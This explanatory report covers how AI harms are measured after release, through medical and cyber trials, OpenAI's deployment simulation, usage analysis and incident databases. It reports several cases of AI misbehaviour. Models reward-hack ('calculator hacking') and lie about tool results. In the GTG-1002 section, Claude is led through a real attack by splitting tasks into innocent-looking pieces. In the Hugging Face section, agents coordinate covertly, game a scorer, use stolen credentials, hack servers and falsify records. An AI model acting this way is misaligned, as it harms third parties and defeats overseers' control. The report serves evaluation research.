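The models used in the trial soon became outdated. The trial ended in January 2026, and RAND published the results on 28 May. Four weeks later, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reported results on the same challenges for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and the total cost was less than $20. Almost none of the participants in the earlier trial, who had eight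 hours and AI chatbots, had solved the harder challenges.

Sperisen and colleagues used simple prompts and no real security knowledge, and intervened only when a process got stuck. They conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now do the same. That seems plausible, although they tested the agent and did not recruit new novices. The challenges also had no active defenders. Still, a government relying on the first study would have believed that most amateurs could not carry out these attacks, when publicly available agents already could.

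When an agent can do the whole job, testing it without a human user gives a good idea of what a novice could do with it. Medical advice is different because a person still has to describe the symptoms, understand the answer and decide what to do.

### The public and medical advice

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran such a trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday symptoms and agreed on the right response to each, on a five-point scale from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Participants read a scenario, chose a level of care and named the conditions they thought relevant.

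The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the last group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, often the National Health Service's. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models and ran a version in which another language model played the patient.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
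|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| People using their usual sources | significantly more often than people using the models | no significant difference from people using the models |

People without an assigned model had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with people who had one, even though the models could usually identify the problem when given all the facts. If a third of the people with models named a relevant condition, about 47% of the people without models would have done so.

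The models mentioned a relevant condition to participants in 66% to 73% of cases, compared with 91% to 99% when they worked alone. Participants often left out important facts. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with incomplete information, and in nine of those the participant never mentioned further symptoms. Even when a model named a relevant condition, participants did not reliably include it in their answers. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of which were correct, and the conditions participants chose were hardly more likely to be correct.

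Small differences in wording could lead to dangerous advice. Two people sent the model very similar descriptions of the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. One got advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

Tests without human participants did not predict these failures. Bean and colleagues selected exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on them while the people using it scored below 20% in the trial. Simulated patients did better than real people, and their results varied much less. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did. This is a reason to be cautious about tests that use simulated users to look for harmful advice, including OpenAI's mental-health tests.

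The trial doesn't show that chatbots made people's decisions about care more dangerous. All the groups tended to underestimate how serious the symptoms were. With 600 responses per group, the margin of error on the difference between two groups is about 5.6 percentage points, so the trial could have missed a real difference of 5 points. A difference of that size would mean 50,000 more or fewer wrong choices per million people with such symptoms.

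### A tool for one job in 15 clinics

Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, used GPT-4o for a much narrower job. Its clinicians are mostly clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. The tool, AI Consult, checks the record for mistakes as a clinician fills it in, but the clinician still makes every decision. A green signal means no concern, yellow offers advice that the clinician can ignore, and red requires the clinician to read a warning before continuing.

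Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics. Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in each clinic access to the tool. For the others, the tool ran in shadow mode, recording the warnings it would have given without showing them. The researchers could therefore compare how often clinicians resolved a serious warning with how often the same kind of problem went away when no warning was shown.

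A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The tool prevented one diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14. These figures imply that the share of visits with a diagnostic error fell from about 35% to 29%, and the share with a treatment error from about 55% to 48%.

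Penda could measure these effects because its trial had few of the uncertainties that come with a chatbot. Penda knew who the users were and what they were trying to do. Every visit produced a similar record, which physicians could judge by the standards of a Kenyan clinic. Real patients could take part because the model advised their clinicians rather than advising them directly, and because Penda had audited 100 cases from an earlier version and found no unsafe advice.

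Penda also had to change how people worked. In the first month, clinicians who saw the warnings left only slightly fewer serious problems unresolved than clinicians who didn't. The difference grew after Penda coached its staff, appointed experienced users to help colleagues and showed clinicians how they compared with their peers. A clinic that installed the same tool without this support might benefit much less.

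The physicians could judge only what clinicians had written down. AI Consult prompts clinicians to record missing details, so some of the apparent improvement may come from better record-keeping. This is most likely for errors in taking the patient's history, which had the largest reduction, 32%. OpenAI paid for the study, helped to analyse it and chose the physicians, though blinding them probably limited any bias in their ratings.

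Better records and fewer errors matter only if patients benefit. Only about 39% of patients answered follow-up calls. Among them, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of those whose clinicians did not, a difference that was not statistically significant. Most people with minor illnesses recover whatever the clinician does, so a large reduction in errors may have little effect on how patients feel a week later. Penda's safety reports contained no case in which the tool's advice had actively caused harm.

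Both trials used GPT-4o. Members of the public who consulted it were worse at naming relevant conditions, while clinicians who received its warnings made fewer mistakes. The effect of a model's help therefore depends on the user and the setting as well as the model.

### What trials can't reach

Each trial covers only a few of the ways people use a general-purpose model. Bean and colleagues used ten scenarios about common conditions, and RAND used three attack chains. Running a trial for every use would be impossible. RAND recommends concentrating on bottlenecks, the tasks where a little help would lead to many more successful attacks. This makes sense for hacking, where specialists know roughly what stops amateurs, but harmful advice has no such bottleneck.

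Paid volunteers also differ from the people whose behaviour the trials are meant to predict. Bean and colleagues paid participants £2.25 each to imagine symptoms, and someone with real chest pain might describe it more fully, or panic and describe it worse. Attackers choose their own targets, may persist for months and can ask friends for help, while participants in the laboratory trial could not study at home or send messages. A determined group might therefore achieve more than the volunteers did, with or without AI, and nobody knows whether AI would help such a group more or less than it helped the volunteers.

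For ethical reasons, trials of the worst harms are the least realistic. Researchers can't let novices make a dangerous virus or attack a working hospital, so they use harmless substitutes and simulated networks. They also can't assign suicidal people to a chatbot that they suspect gives bad advice. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports a small pilot, recommends formal ethics review even where the law does not require it. It also argues that such studies cannot rely on traditional statistical significance and should combine numbers with close observation of participants. Observation can reveal why people fail, as the medical transcripts did, but governments sometimes need numbers to know whether a model raises the success rate by a fifth or doubles it.

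Models also change faster than researchers can publish. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024 and published in February 2026. Hong and colleagues let participants use GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which came out during their laboratory trial. This kept the trial more realistic, but the result describes a mixture of models. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises keeping one version throughout, which gives a clearer result, but people may have stopped using that model by the time the study is published. Researchers can save time by repeating the same tasks with each new model, as RAND did, although the comparison group's results will also go out of date as people get better at using AI.

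Even a large trial can't reliably detect an increase in rare harms. Suppose a chatbot doubles the chance that a conversation leads to serious injury, from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. By the same formula as before, a trial would need about 257,000 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting the increase. With nearly 40,000 visits in total, Penda's study had less than a tenth of that number in each group.

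## Evidence from real conversations, before and after release

Researchers could hardly recruit half a million people for a trial, but the largest developers have records of far more conversations than that. These records show what people ask, which test designers can only guess. A developer can use them before release to estimate how a new model will behave, and afterwards to look for harm that its tests missed.

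### Replaying old conversations with a new model

In June 2026, OpenAI published its version of deployment simulation, in which a new model answers messages that people sent to an older one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested it on GPT-5 series models in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

The developer first removes identifying details from recent conversations and randomly samples users' messages from them. For each message, it keeps the conversation through that message and deletes everything after it, including the old model's reply. Suppose someone asked GPT-5.2 about a new heart medicine and, a few messages later, whether they could skip a dose. If the sample includes the question about the dose, GPT-5.4 receives the conversation through that question and writes its own answer.

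An automated audit then searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before. The developer adds any important ones to its list of known problems and writes grading instructions for each problem. An automatic grader marks every answer. If K of N answers show a problem, the forecast rate is

(K + ½) / (N + 1).

The extra half prevents a forecast of zero. If the grader flags none of 200,000 answers, for example, the forecast is 0.25 per 100,000. After release, the developer runs the same grader on the new model's real conversations and compares the two rates.

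Williams and colleagues tracked 20 problems in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The problems included unsafe answers about self-harm, help with violent crime, and lying about tool results. The sample covers only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excludes business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, the Codex coding agent, and the API through which other companies' software uses the models. None of the 20 problems is specific to hacking, and many attackers probably work through Codex or the API. The results are therefore much more informative about harmful advice than about help with cyberattacks.

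### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues measure error by dividing the larger of the forecast and actual rates by the smaller. A forecast of 15 per 100,000 and a forecast of 6.7 are both wrong by a factor of 1.5 if the actual rate is 10. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives 1.5 as the median error across all the forecasts. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

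| Problem | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusions or mania | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Unsafe answers about self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

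The rate of lying about tools tripled, as forecast. The forecast for emotional reliance was too low by a factor of three, and the forecast for fabricated facts was less than half the actual rate.

A median error of 1.5 is less impressive than it sounds because many of the rates hardly changed between models. For the 20 GPT-5.4 forecasts, assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 would also have given a median error of about 1.5. In the comparison that Williams and colleagues had planned in advance, the simulation beat this assumption for 11 of the 20 problems and was no better overall.

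The simulation did better where rates changed a lot, with the smaller error for eight of the 11 problems whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Developers care most about these cases, but they learn which problems these are only after release. Before release, a developer could not have known that the forecast for lying about tools deserved more trust than the one for fabricated facts.

OpenAI also reports that the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 large changes (92%) in forbidden content, such as hate and extremism, across three releases. OpenAI's usual test, made of prompts that had caused trouble before, got seven of the 13 right. With so few cases, the 95% interval for the simulation runs from about 64% to nearly 100%. Nine of the 13 changes come from releases that Williams and colleagues studied after the outcomes already existed. The simulation got the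 other four right, all for GPT-5.4, which is encouraging but a very small sample.

Williams and colleagues also made only some of their GPT-5.4 forecasts before the model's release. They registered a first set on 6 March 2026, then made the simulation more realistic and registered a new set on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. They later found that they had recorded GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, an error that had favoured their method. They corrected and disclosed it, but no outsider with access to the conversations has checked the rest.

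### Finding a problem that nobody was looking for

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. OpenAI classifies this as reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn rewards in training without doing what its developers wanted. A test designer would be unlikely to think of this example, so it is a good case for an open-ended search.

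Williams and colleagues found that their audit would have discovered the problem before GPT-5.1's release. But they showed this in hindsight, already knowing that the problem existed. The problem was also fairly common, so it was easier to find than most new problems would be. The simulation underestimated the problem's rate in GPT-5.4 by a factor of 21, the largest error in the study.

For GPT-5.4, the audit found no new kind of misaligned behaviour in about 700,000 real conversations. Williams and colleagues conclude that none occurred more often than about 3 times in 100,000. This conclusion assumes that the audit detects any new behaviour that appears at least ten times in the sample. Calculator hacking is the only evidence for that assumption, and a subtler problem, such as slightly overconfident medical advice, might appear hundreds of times without the audit flagging it as new.

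### Where the simulation and real use differ

To find out why forecasts were wrong, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own real conversations. Because users had really sent these messages, any remaining difference in the model's behavior had to come from the simulation itself, for example from tools that worked differently. The simulation accounted for most of the largest errors. Without its effect, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. OpenAI has since changed the software it considers the main cause, so later forecasts may be better.

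The remaining errors come from changes in what people ask. While a single model was in service, the rate of a problem often varied more from week to week than it did between successive models, although OpenAI was also changing the models' instructions during that time. Using only the most recent conversations would probably help, but not with uses that a new model first makes possible, because nobody has had those conversations yet.

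Each replay also ends after one reply, so it can't show what else a person might have asked after getting a different answer from the new model. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns and found no meaningful improvement, but they describe those experiments as preliminary. Having another model play the user may not solve this, since Bean and colleagues found in their medical trial that results from simulated patients correlated only weakly with results from real people.

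Because the method uses a random sample, OpenAI does not expect it to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages.

The comparison with real use can't detect some grading errors. If the grader misses half of the dangerous answers about medicines, it will do so both in the simulation and after release, so the forecast could match the measured rate perfectly while both are half the true rate. For some problems, such as fabricated facts, the grader also depends on the model's reasoning to indicate that a claim is false.

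Replayed conversations have a major advantage over most tests because models rarely recognise them as tests. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 classified about 5% of replayed conversations and about 5% of real ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of material from conventional tests.

### Simulating an agent's tools

Replaying a chat requires only the text, but an agent may also use files, databases and websites that have changed since the original conversation. Giving an unreleased model access to the live versions would be dangerous because it could delete files or leak information. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model, GPT-5.4, imitate the tools by writing a plausible result for each command the agent issued.

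They tried this with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. GPT-5.4 could make its results more realistic by consulting the record of the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of real commands and results, and read-only versions of network services. It could also run commands on the copied code if they needed nothing outside it.

As a check, a program based on GPT-5.4 tried to tell the real end of each session from a simulated one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with all of it, which is about what guessing would give. GPT-5.4 could therefore no longer tell the difference, but a stronger model under test might. When the researchers simulated GPT-5.4's own sessions, the rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones. Forecasting a new model's behaviour is harder, because the model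 may take actions unlike any in the records.

Deployers can run simpler simulations of their own products. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how Nubank, a digital bank, tests its customer-service agents before customers use them. The bank can run 100 simulated conversations in under ten minutes, and the simulations have exposed failed tool calls and a misconfigured server. Tools that would change a customer's records return invented results, so the simulation tests which tool the agent chooses but not the effect on the customer's account. Nubank therefore still relies on live evaluation for deployment decisions.

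### A public substitute for private conversations

Outsiders can't replay ChatGPT conversations because OpenAI keeps them private, but they can replay WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for sharing their chats. Williams and colleagues had three models answer messages from 100,000 of these conversations and compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in real ChatGPT use. The rates differed by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's own recent conversations. With WildChat, they correctly identified which of two models would show more of a given problem 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

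Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the comparison to five models. About 95% of the WildChat estimates were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to separate common problems from rare ones, but not for a developer to tell whether a new model is twice as bad as the last one. For six agent-related problems, such as lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the others. This is unsurprising, since about two-thirds of the conversations contain at most two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting.

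Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank 15 models from four developers, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each answer was misaligned in any way. Eleven of these models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated tester, and the two rankings were almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.97. This may be because models that behave well in ordinary chats also behave well under pressure. But Sheahan and Carroll suggest it may be because Petri's overall scores mostly reflect everyday faults, such as making things up or complying too readily. If so, the agreement is little evidence about the severe failures that Petri is meant to find. They also acknowledge that GPT-5.4 may favour other OpenAI models when judging.

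An outside auditor can use WildChat without anyone's permission, but only a developer can check whether the results match current use. OpenAI has made this comparison for its own models. Nobody knows whether WildChat predicts the behaviour of other developers' models as well, since all its conversations were with ChatGPT models.

### Watching how people use a released model

After release, a developer no longer has to guess what people will ask, but it still has to find the important conversations among millions without having staff read private messages. *Clio* (Anthropic, December 2024) describes a tool for this, which the company has since renamed Anthropic Insights.

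Claude reads each conversation and notes features such as the topic, the language and the number of turns, leaving out private details. The software groups similar conversations into clusters, Claude gives each cluster a title and a summary, and the software arranges the clusters into broader categories. Analysts see only the clusters. Anthropic hides any cluster with too few users or conversations, and Claude checks the summaries for details that could identify someone.

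In a million conversations with Claude, the largest category was web and mobile app development, at just over 10%, followed by education at more than 7% and business strategy and operations at nearly 6%. A developer that tested only these three categories would miss more than three-quarters of use, including thousands of smaller clusters on subjects such as dream interpretation, disaster preparedness and crossword hints.

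Clusters can also reveal misuse that isn't visible in any single conversation. In September 2024, Anthropic found a network of automated accounts that were using similar prompts to produce spam for manipulating search results, although no individual conversation broke Anthropic's rules. Attackers who split a hacking task across several accounts might leave a similar pattern, but a small group that varied its prompts could easily stay below the minimum size for a cluster. That minimum protects people's privacy, but it also hides some of the rarest uses, which may include the most dangerous ones.

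Anthropic compared the clusters with the results of the automatic classifiers it already used to detect misuse. The classifiers had sometimes missed forbidden content when a user asked for a translation. They had also flagged harmless conversations, including security questions from programmers and discussions of combat in Dungeons & Dragons. The two systems broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, but both use language models, so they may miss some of the same things.

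In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside research groups put their own questions to the tool. Anthropic's *enabling independent research* (2026) reports that each studied about 250,000 conversations. A group at Stanford University found that in more than half, people gave Claude work that affects others or is hard to undo. People did this most when they wanted professional guidance, especially on law or money. Earlier research had suggested that people kept such work for themselves. If the finding is right, a wrong answer in an ordinary conversation could do more damage than developers might have assumed.

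The Stanford result depends on how Claude interpreted the word "consequential". The researchers could not check this because they saw only the final categories and percentages, not the conversations. Anthropic acknowledges that a badly worded question can produce misleading categories and that such errors are hard to catch. The groups practised on WildChat, where they could read everything, but some questions that worked well there gave misleading results on Claude's conversations. Anthropic also altered or removed some clusters that described how users had evaded its safeguards, though these made up less than 5% of each study.

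Usage analysis measures exposure better than it measures harm. It can show that many people ask about medicines, and perhaps how often the answers are wrong, but the record usually ends before anyone acts on an answer, so it doesn't show whether they were harmed.

### Three hundred thousand medical calls

Bengio and colleagues cite a study of more than 300,000 medical interactions, which is probably *Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)*. It covers more than 307,000 calls with an AI care agent. The agent explained conditions to patients, followed up after treatment and handled administration, but did not diagnose illness. More than 6,200 American nurses and doctors took part in the evaluation. When they flagged a possible error, nurses reviewed it first, and physicians made the final decision where necessary.

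Despite the study's title, the calls appear to come from testing before release rather than from patients using a finished product. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), which seems to describe the same evaluation, places it before the agent's real-world deployment. It reports that correct advice rose from about 80% in the earliest version to 99.58% in the final one. Wrong advice that risked severe harm fell from 0.33% to zero, which the paper describes as "complete elimination of severe harm risk".

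Observing no severe errors does not justify that claim. The 95% interval for the final version's rate of correct advice runs from 99.53% to 99.63%, which implies a sample of roughly 64,000 calls. If none of these contained a severe error, then by the rule of three, the upper limit on the severe error rate is about 1 in 21,000, or 47 per million calls. That would still be far below the 3,300 per million implied by the first version's rate. The limit applies only to calls like those in the study, and real patients may describe their symptoms less clearly than the people in it did.

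Studies of patients using medical chatbots in real life are much harder to find. *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot for Parkinson's disease* reports a literature search up to August 2026 that returned more than 3,700 records. In the closest earlier evaluations in real use, physicians supervised the model. Reviews have repeatedly called the lack of assessment after deployment a critical gap.

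### Detected attacks

Developers also publish accounts of attackers they have caught. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that it had disrupted the GTG-1002 campaign, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. According to Anthropic, Claude did most of the work. The hackers had split the attack into innocent-looking tasks and told Claude it was helping with legitimate security testing. Claude also made mistakes, such as claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work.

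This is stronger evidence than a simulated network can provide, because the targets were real. It shows that a model that refuses openly harmful requests can still do much of a real attack. But it does not show how much Claude added, because a state-sponsored group already has skilled hackers and other tools, and nobody ran the same campaign without Claude.

Bengio and colleagues note that several AI companies' security analyses describe state-linked groups and other attackers using their tools, so GTG-1002 was not an isolated case. Such reports show that misuse happens, but they don't reliably show how often. If attackers try to misuse a model 100 times each year, and the developer catches 10% of attempts one year and 20% the next, the number of reported cases will double from 10 to 20 even though the number of attempts has not changed. Attackers who run an open-weight model on their own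 computers will not appear in any developer's report. For scams and fraud, Bengio and colleagues say that systematic data on prevalence and severity remain limited.

### Counting incidents

Other organisations compile databases of harm involving AI, largely from public reports. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index, which counted 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The number more than doubled in two years, but this does not prove that AI has become more dangerous to use. If use had tripled between 2024 and 2025, for instance, incidents per use would have fallen by almost half. Journalists may also have become more interested in such stories.

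To estimate risk from a count of incidents, researchers need a denominator, such as the number of users or conversations. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. If all 362 incidents in 2025 had involved these systems, that would be about one for every two million weekly users. The true rate of harm is very likely higher. In the ChatGPT traffic OpenAI studied, its graders flagged about 320 of every million GPT-5.4 replies for encouraging emotional reliance. Most of those replies probably did no lasting damage, but hardly any of them would be recorded in an incident database.

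Williams and Scurrell consider the official counts severe underestimates. Companies have commercial reasons not to publicise failures, and laws such as the EU's AI Act require them to report only serious cases. Many companies may also not know about the harm their products cause. Williams and Scurrell cite a survey in which fewer than half of organisations monitored the AI they were using, and a study that found post-release surveillance plans for only 9% of AI health tools registered with the American drug regulator.

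Some kinds of harm are also more likely to be reported than others. A chatbot that tells a child to touch a live plug makes a striking story, and the parents may have a recording. Someone who follows bad advice about a pension may not discover the loss for years, and may then blame the market. A victim of a cyberattack usually can't tell whether the attacker used a model. Incident databases are therefore most useful as a source of new test cases, because even one well-documented incident can reveal something evaluators had overlooked.

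### Harm that builds up over many messages

A model can also give a safe answer at first and a dangerous one later. *TAF-MED* (2026) tests this with 500 medical scenarios, each with three messages from a user who intends to treat themselves. The researchers ran each scenario on eight models, producing 4,000 conversations. A language model judged the answers, and two physicians independently marked 400 of the conversations.

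In 61.4% of the conversations that began with a safe answer, a later answer was unsafe. The figure ranged from 24.4% for the best model to 96.2% for the worst. A test that stopped after one answer would have missed all of these failures, and a developer that compared only first answers could choose the wrong model. The scenarios are meant to put pressure on the model, so the percentages are not estimates of how often ordinary users get unsafe advice.

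Three messages are very few compared with the months some people spend talking to a chatbot. If a lonely person talks to one every evening for half a year, each reply might be kind and accurate, and a grader who read any one of them would probably pass it. But the person might gradually stop seeing friends, and no single reply would show that harm. Someone with thoughts of self-harm might also get worse over the same period, so that a reply that was harmless in the first week would be dangerous in the twentieth.

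Deployment simulation can miss this kind of harm because its graders mark only the last reply. OpenAI's tests with simulated users are longer, but a simulated user cannot lose friends or become ill. Williams and Scurrell argue that checks on content before release cannot, even in principle, detect harm that accumulates over months. They also think that testers, who are mostly adults with technical jobs, are badly placed to predict how a teenager will respond. According to a survey they cite, 72% of Americans aged 13 to 17 have used AI companions, which are chatbots that act as a friend or partner.

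Much of what the public knows about the worst cases comes from lawsuits. Williams and Scurrell describe a 14-year-old who had been using an AI companion and died by suicide in February 2024. Such lawsuits allege that companions encouraged dependence, discouraged young people from seeking help and gave them details of suicide methods. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, and the company acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

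Lawsuits can reveal a person's whole history with a chatbot, which no fixed test or random sample of messages contains. Evaluators can use these histories to see how the model's replies changed and when it could have directed the person to help. But families sue only after terrible outcomes, and their lawyers choose which messages to quote. Evaluators also can't tell from one person's history what would have happened without the chatbot, especially if the person was already ill. Other people may have had similar conversations and recovered, or found them helpful.

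To learn how common such harm is, developers would have to count people as well as messages. If a grader flags 320 replies in a million for encouraging emotional reliance, 320 people might have received one each, or ten people might have received 32 each. The second is probably much more dangerous, but the rate per message is the same. Williams and colleagues removed the identifiers that linked conversations to accounts, so their published rates cannot distinguish between the two. A developer could follow a group of volunteers over several months, grade the replies they receive, and ask about their health and friendships, though the people at greatest risk might be the least likely to volunteer.

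## What outside evaluators have been given, and what they could conclude

Developers hold most of the evidence about their own models, including users' conversations, the records of internal tests and the models themselves. An outside evaluator sees what the developer agrees to show, for as long as the developer allows. These terms have varied widely and largely explain what each evaluator could establish.

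### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though their instructions did not mention attacking it. The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff members carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit.

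The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a flag. ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be exploited that way, so many agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. But they all downloaded software packages from the same internal store, and some agents that were looking for a way to cheat noticed traces of the others there. These agents started leaving messages in the store as the names of new folders. About 1,200 agents eventually exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

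Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without solving the tasks. But they expected the scoring program to read the record of their work and reject flags obtained this way. They hoped to learn how the scorer worked from records of other ExploitGym runs stored at Hugging Face. On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The next day, agents uploaded malicious datasets and ran their own code on the company's servers. About 700 agents took part in the attack. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never set up the check the agents were trying to beat, so the flags they already had would have passed.

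An evaluator who tested only OpenAI's public products would not have seen any of this. It happened during internal testing, and about 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, but OpenAI had turned off the classifiers that normally block hacking requests. METR thinks the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but its investigation did not cover this question.

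### Six days at OpenAI

METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the benchmark contributed to the misbehaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question. The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach extended, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

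The investigators were originally due to spend two days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. That selection can show how the attack worked, but not what share of agents joined it, because agents that stayed out would be less likely to appear. After METR pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited the investigators back for two more two-day visits. On the last visit, OpenAI added nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of them duplicates, from a search for any agent that had used the main message board. METR could then establish that of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined it.

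The investigators also checked whether the new collection was complete by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the collection included the agents behind well over 95% of the messages. Even if they traced all 100, by the rule of three, up to 3% of all messages could still have come from agents missing from the collection.

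The investigators could not query the main model. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, so its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a reasonable precaution, but it prevented the investigators from recreating the moment when an agent found the message board and changing one thing at a time, such as giving the agent a task it could solve. Without that experiment, which would have been very informative, they had to infer the agents' motives from what the agents wrote. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, but joined anyway because they thought it would help the group.

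The investigators also had far too much to read, with many transcripts running to millions of tokens, so they had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis. This used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, and METR took no other payment. The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages and made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. One missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two datasets. The analysis also did not make clear that an agent in the attack was being deceptive when it used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent-sounding description. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but is not confident that it would have caught them.

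At least 96 of the transcripts contained falsified records, in which an agent appeared to run one command but actually ran another. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests of the technique, but a more skilful forgery would be harder to spot.

Even so, METR's investigation corrected an important part of an earlier account by The Decoder, a technology news site, which had reported that the agents' goal was to steal test solutions. METR found that they were mostly trying to learn how the scorer worked, and that many were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. OpenAI might therefore have done a lot to reduce the agents' motive by removing the impossible tasks, while better protection for the answers would have done little.

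METR's findings therefore explain one incident well, but they do not show how likely another is or what the same models would do for an ordinary user. They also give evaluators a specific test that few would have thought of beforehand, which is to check whether agents that are supposed to be separate find a way to communicate and, if so, what they do next.

### Four days with GPT-6 Astra

Evaluators who test a model before its release usually have little time. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological abilities, five business days with GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and then received only four business days, or six calendar days. Under AEF-1, the standard SecureBio follows, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

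AEF-1 is a voluntary standard for the minimum conditions of an outside evaluation. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test models. Evaluators who adopt it answer a list of questions about how they worked and what conflicts of interest they had. SecureBio, which helped write the standard, explains how it applies it:

- It asks for a version of the model close to the one the public will get, and also for versions without safety filters or safety training. It discloses which versions it received, and says so if its access was inadequate.
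- It accepts no payment that depends on the results, and it discloses all funding.
- It chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and the public report.
- It publishes enough detail about the tests, settings and access period for readers to interpret the results.

The standard can't make a developer provide any of this, but it does make the shortfall public. That is how people outside the two organisations know that SecureBio had four days.

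A short deadline affects some tests more than others. A computer can run an existing set of questions in a few hours, but experts who explore a model without a script need time to follow up what they find. The red team in the earlier example finds a serious flaw 90% of the time, so its clean result reduced a 50% chance of a flaw to 9%. Suppose it needs 20 days to reach that 90%, and its chance of finding the flaw is the same each day. In four days, it would find the flaw only 37% of the time, and a clean result would still leave a 39% chance of one. These figures are invented, and a real team might find the easy flaws early or spend the first two days setting up, but a clean result from a rushed evaluation still deserves less weight.

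Other outside evaluators have also had little time to test models. Apollo Research had only three days with Astra. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which also studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. SecureBio also had only short access to OpenAI's previous models, including GPT-5.5, which it could test from 2 to 9 April 2026.

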